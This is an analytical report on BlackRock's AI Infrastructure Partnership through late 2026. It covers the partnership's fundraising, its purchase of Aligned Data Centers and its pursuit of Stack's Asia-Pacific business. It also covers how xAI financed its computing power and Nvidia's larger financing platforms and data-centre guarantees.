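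AIP's membership would make it awkward for the partnership to enforce rules on its tenants. If xAI became a tenant, AIP would have to enforce the rules against one of its own members. If OpenAI or Anthropic became a tenant, xAI might benefit from strict enforcement. The records needed for oversight would also contain the details of power, location and timing that competitors most want to see. A regulator would do better to collect these records directly from the tenants.

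## What has happened since, and did membership matter?

By early December 2026, AIP had completed one purchase. In the same period, xAI expanded in its own buildings, and Nvidia began arranging AI financing on a much larger scale than AIP's.

### AIP's money and its one purchase

AIP seems to have raised about $12.5 billion by January 2026, 16 months after its launch. The figure comes from CNBC's Jim Cramer, in an interview with Larry Fink that appears in BlackRock's *Q4 Earnings*. Cramer didn't name AIP, but he mentioned a $30 billion goal, which matches AIP's, and Fink didn't correct him. At that pace AIP would reach its target in late 2027, though funds rarely raise money evenly.

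AIP's announcements in July and August 2026 give no newer total and still describe the $30 billion as a goal. In October, Fink told investors that BlackRock had raised $68 billion for private markets in twelve months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *BlackRock's $68 billion private markets raise signals a fee model shift* (2026). That figure covers all of BlackRock's private funds, and Fink didn't give AIP's share.

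In October 2025, AIP, MGX and GIP agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers from funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management and their co-investors. Aligned designs, builds and runs data centres in the United States and Latin America. The buyers hoped to complete the purchase by the end of June 2026 but completed it on 21 July. Fink called the purchase AIP's "first deployment", so the fund had gone 22 months without investing anything.

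The deal gave Aligned an enterprise value of about $40 billion, which is the price of its shares plus its debts, minus its cash. If Aligned owed $15 billion more than it held in cash, the buyers would have paid $25 billion for the shares. The buyers haven't published the actual split between shares and net debt, or how much each of them paid, so AIP could have spent most of its $12.5 billion on Aligned or only a small part of it.

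The $5 billion of growth capital that Aligned's buyers committed at closing matters more for computing capacity than the purchase itself, which created none because the money for the shares went to the previous owners. In an interview in Essaid's *MGX, AIP and BlackRock’s GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*, AIP's vice chairman, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, had predicted equity spending of perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over five years, so the commitment was at the low end of his range.

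If the $5 billion is all equity, and Aligned Data Centers borrows against it in AIP's planned proportions, it could pay for about $17 billion of construction. A data centre, including power and cooling but not computers, commonly costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. On those assumptions, the money would pay for between 1.1 and 1.7 gigawatts, compared with the more than 6.4 gigawatts of operational and planned capacity that Aligned already counted when the sale closed.

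AIP has been trying to make a second purchase. In June 2026, The Star's *BlackRock-backed AIP eyes Stack data centres* (2026) reported AIP's early interest in the Asia-Pacific business of Stack Infrastructure, another data-centre company. Warner's *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (2026) reported that by late September AIP and the Australian investor IFM were in exclusive talks to buy the business for as much as $25 billion. Stack has sites in Australia, Japan and Malaysia. Malaysia isn't in the OECD, so AIP would have to count it as a "partner country" to stay within the plan it announced in March 2025.

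On 25 November Bloomberg reported that the buyers in those talks were considering a lower offer because the data-centre industry had become more volatile, according to the Korean article *블랙록, 스택 인프라 아·태 데이터센터 인수가 낮추나* (황, 2026). AIP may need more money, because buying Stack for $25 billion with 30% equity would require $7.5 billion from the buyers, on top of whatever AIP has already put into Aligned.

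### Who rents from Aligned?

Yahia told Essaid that all the hyperscalers rent from Aligned and that they make up more than 80% of its business. Fink said in the January interview that hyperscalers usually sign leases of 15 to 20 years, and that BlackRock builds "the shell and infrastructure" while the tenants "build the inside". He was talking about BlackRock's work in general, but this is also the kind of business AIP bought.

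Lenders like these tenants best. Less than 20% of Aligned's business comes from everyone else, including smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, ordinary businesses, and any frontier developer that rents directly.

Yahia, the fund's vice chairman, suggested that xAI would be a customer. He said that "Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia bring the technology expertise and the offtake", and called the three companies end users of the infrastructure. Offtake is a commitment to buy what a project produces, which for a data centre means renting space. This is the clearest public statement of why AIP wanted xAI as a member.

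It is weak evidence that xAI has rented anything, though. Yahia mentioned no lease, and he was speaking nine months before AIP owned a data centre. Aligned did not name xAI as a customer in either of its announcements about the sale. Landlords often keep their tenants' names confidential, so xAI could have an unannounced lease. It could also rent computers from a cloud company that keeps them in an Aligned building.

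### How xAI got its computing power

AIP had no data centre to offer xAI for the first 16 months of xAI's membership, a long wait for a company that had put its first supercomputer into service in 122 days.

xAI didn't wait. It had installed the first Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. In March 2025, shortly before it joined AIP, it bought a warehouse of about a million square feet elsewhere in the city for a second site, Colossus 2. At the end of 2025 it bought another building just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It also acquired an old power station site in Southaven and relied heavily on gas turbines, which it could install much faster than a utility could build a new grid connection. xAI was therefore finding its own buildings and power, the two things AIP planned to invest in.

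The chips were a bigger expense, and xAI found outside money for some of them. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, an xAI shareholder. The Valor fund was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leasing it to xAI, so xAI could use the chips without paying the full price upfront.

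Nvidia was an anchor investor in the Valor fund, which spent its money on Nvidia's chips. This is a much more direct case of circular financing than anything known about AIP. Apollo's involvement shows that outside investors were also willing to take part.

Some of AIP's members helped xAI by buying its shares, and xAI could spend that money wherever it liked. AIP doesn't deserve credit for this help, because those members already owned xAI shares when xAI joined the fund.

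xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which gives it a much larger company to borrow through and probably makes it less dependent on partners like AIP. It is unclear whether SpaceX took over xAI's membership.

### Nvidia's larger plans

Nvidia gains when AIP adds data centres, but the gain so far looks small. As a rule of thumb, computers and other equipment make up three quarters of a data centre's cost, so $17 billion of new buildings would hold about $50 billion of equipment. Nvidia would share those sales with other suppliers over several years, and it already earns more than that in profit in a single quarter.

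In August 2026 Nvidia announced a far larger plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The six firms would set up "financing platforms" to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. Like AIP's $100 billion, this is a target. Nvidia says the sum is not its own revenue, a single fund or a promise to one customer.

The main difference from AIP is that the new platforms invest in the computers themselves and make them available to AI developers, cloud companies and other businesses that can't raise enough money cheaply. AIP buys buildings and power supplies and leaves the tenant to find the money for computers.

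Computers are riskier to lend against than buildings because they lose value much faster. Suppose investors buy $1 billion of computers and lease them out for five years. The rent repays $750 million of the cost, with interest, and the investors need the computers' residual value, which is what they are worth when the lease ends, to cover the other $250 million. If newer chips have made the computers unattractive and the investors can sell them for only $100 million, they lose $150 million.

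Nvidia may provide "residual-value support" for up to 25% of a project. If Nvidia had guaranteed the full $250 million in this example, it would pay the missing $150 million. The investors would then care much less about how quickly Nvidia's next generation of chips makes the last one obsolete.

Nvidia argues that its chips hold their value. It points out that customers still use its A100, which came out in 2020, and that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Both facts support its argument, but a 38% rise in five months also suggests a shortage. The guarantees would cost Nvidia most in a glut, when its sales would probably be falling too.

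For the same reason, Nvidia is only partly right that the platforms resolve the worry about circular financing. Most of the money would come from investors who judge each project for themselves, so Nvidia would not simply be paying for its own sales. But those investors would judge a project more favorably if Nvidia had agreed to cover some of their losses.

Nvidia has also backed data centres without AIP. Its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 includes a guarantee for a data-centre project in Piketon, Ohio, with 4.25 gigawatts of computing load, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. The guarantee covers the costs of the data centre, its power and the transmission work. Nvidia's total liability under this and related guarantees can't exceed $105 billion. The tenant's name is redacted in the public copy of the contract,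 but the tenant is almost certainly OpenAI, because the cap matches the one on Nvidia's guarantees of SB Energy's leases to OpenAI.

The cap is the most Nvidia could lose, and the company may never pay anything. But the cap is larger than the $100 billion AIP hopes to invest in total.

| | AIP | August 2026 platforms | Ohio guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supports | Data centres and their power supply | Mainly computing equipment | A data centre, its power and transmission |
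| Size | Up to $100 billion, including debt | More than $500 billion, over time | Up to $105 billion of liability, with related guarantees |
| Nvidia's part | Technical adviser and, according to The Star, an investor | Supplier; may support up to 25% of a project | Guarantor for the tenant |

### What would have happened without AIP?

Aligned would almost certainly have kept growing without AIP. It had two sites and 85 megawatts when Macquarie bought it in 2018 (Dina, 2026, *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*). In January 2025, before Nvidia and xAI joined AIP, it announced more than $12 billion of new equity and debt. Under its previous owners, its operational and planned capacity then rose from more than 5 gigawatts when it agreed to the sale to more than 6.4 gigawatts when the sale closed. Some of that capacity is only planned, and Aligned may have planned more because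 it knew richer owners were coming.

Someone else would probably have bought Aligned if Macquarie had still wanted to sell. When the talks became public, Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Nears $40 Billion Aligned Data Centers Deal* (2025) described GIP as the buyer, with MGX involved. Both already invested in data centres, and MGX had a stake in Vantage, another developer. The two might have bought Aligned without AIP, perhaps with more debt or another partner. The number of bidders for Stack's Asian business also suggests that good data-centre companies can readily find buyers.

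AIP's most plausible effect was to make more money available. It gave Kuwait's sovereign fund and Temasek a way to invest alongside GIP and MGX, and it may have made the $5 billion for Aligned's expansion larger or faster to arrange. Some of this would have happened anyway, since GIP could have offered the same investors one of its other funds. GIP and AIP overlap considerably. AIP's chief executive, Will Brilliant, is also GIP's global head of digital infrastructure, according to BlackRock.

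The two new members' effect on fundraising is harder to judge. If some investors joined because of Nvidia's name, its membership helped AIP more than it helped Nvidia, and the same could be true of xAI.

Joining AIP probably made little difference to xAI. It started work on Colossus 2 before it joined, found its own power, and got chips through a fund unconnected to AIP.

Nvidia might have gained a closer relationship with BlackRock, which later became one of its six partners in the financing platforms. But the other five are not members of AIP, and BlackRock had plenty of reason to work with the leading chip supplier anyway. Nvidia would very likely have launched the platforms even if AIP had never existed.
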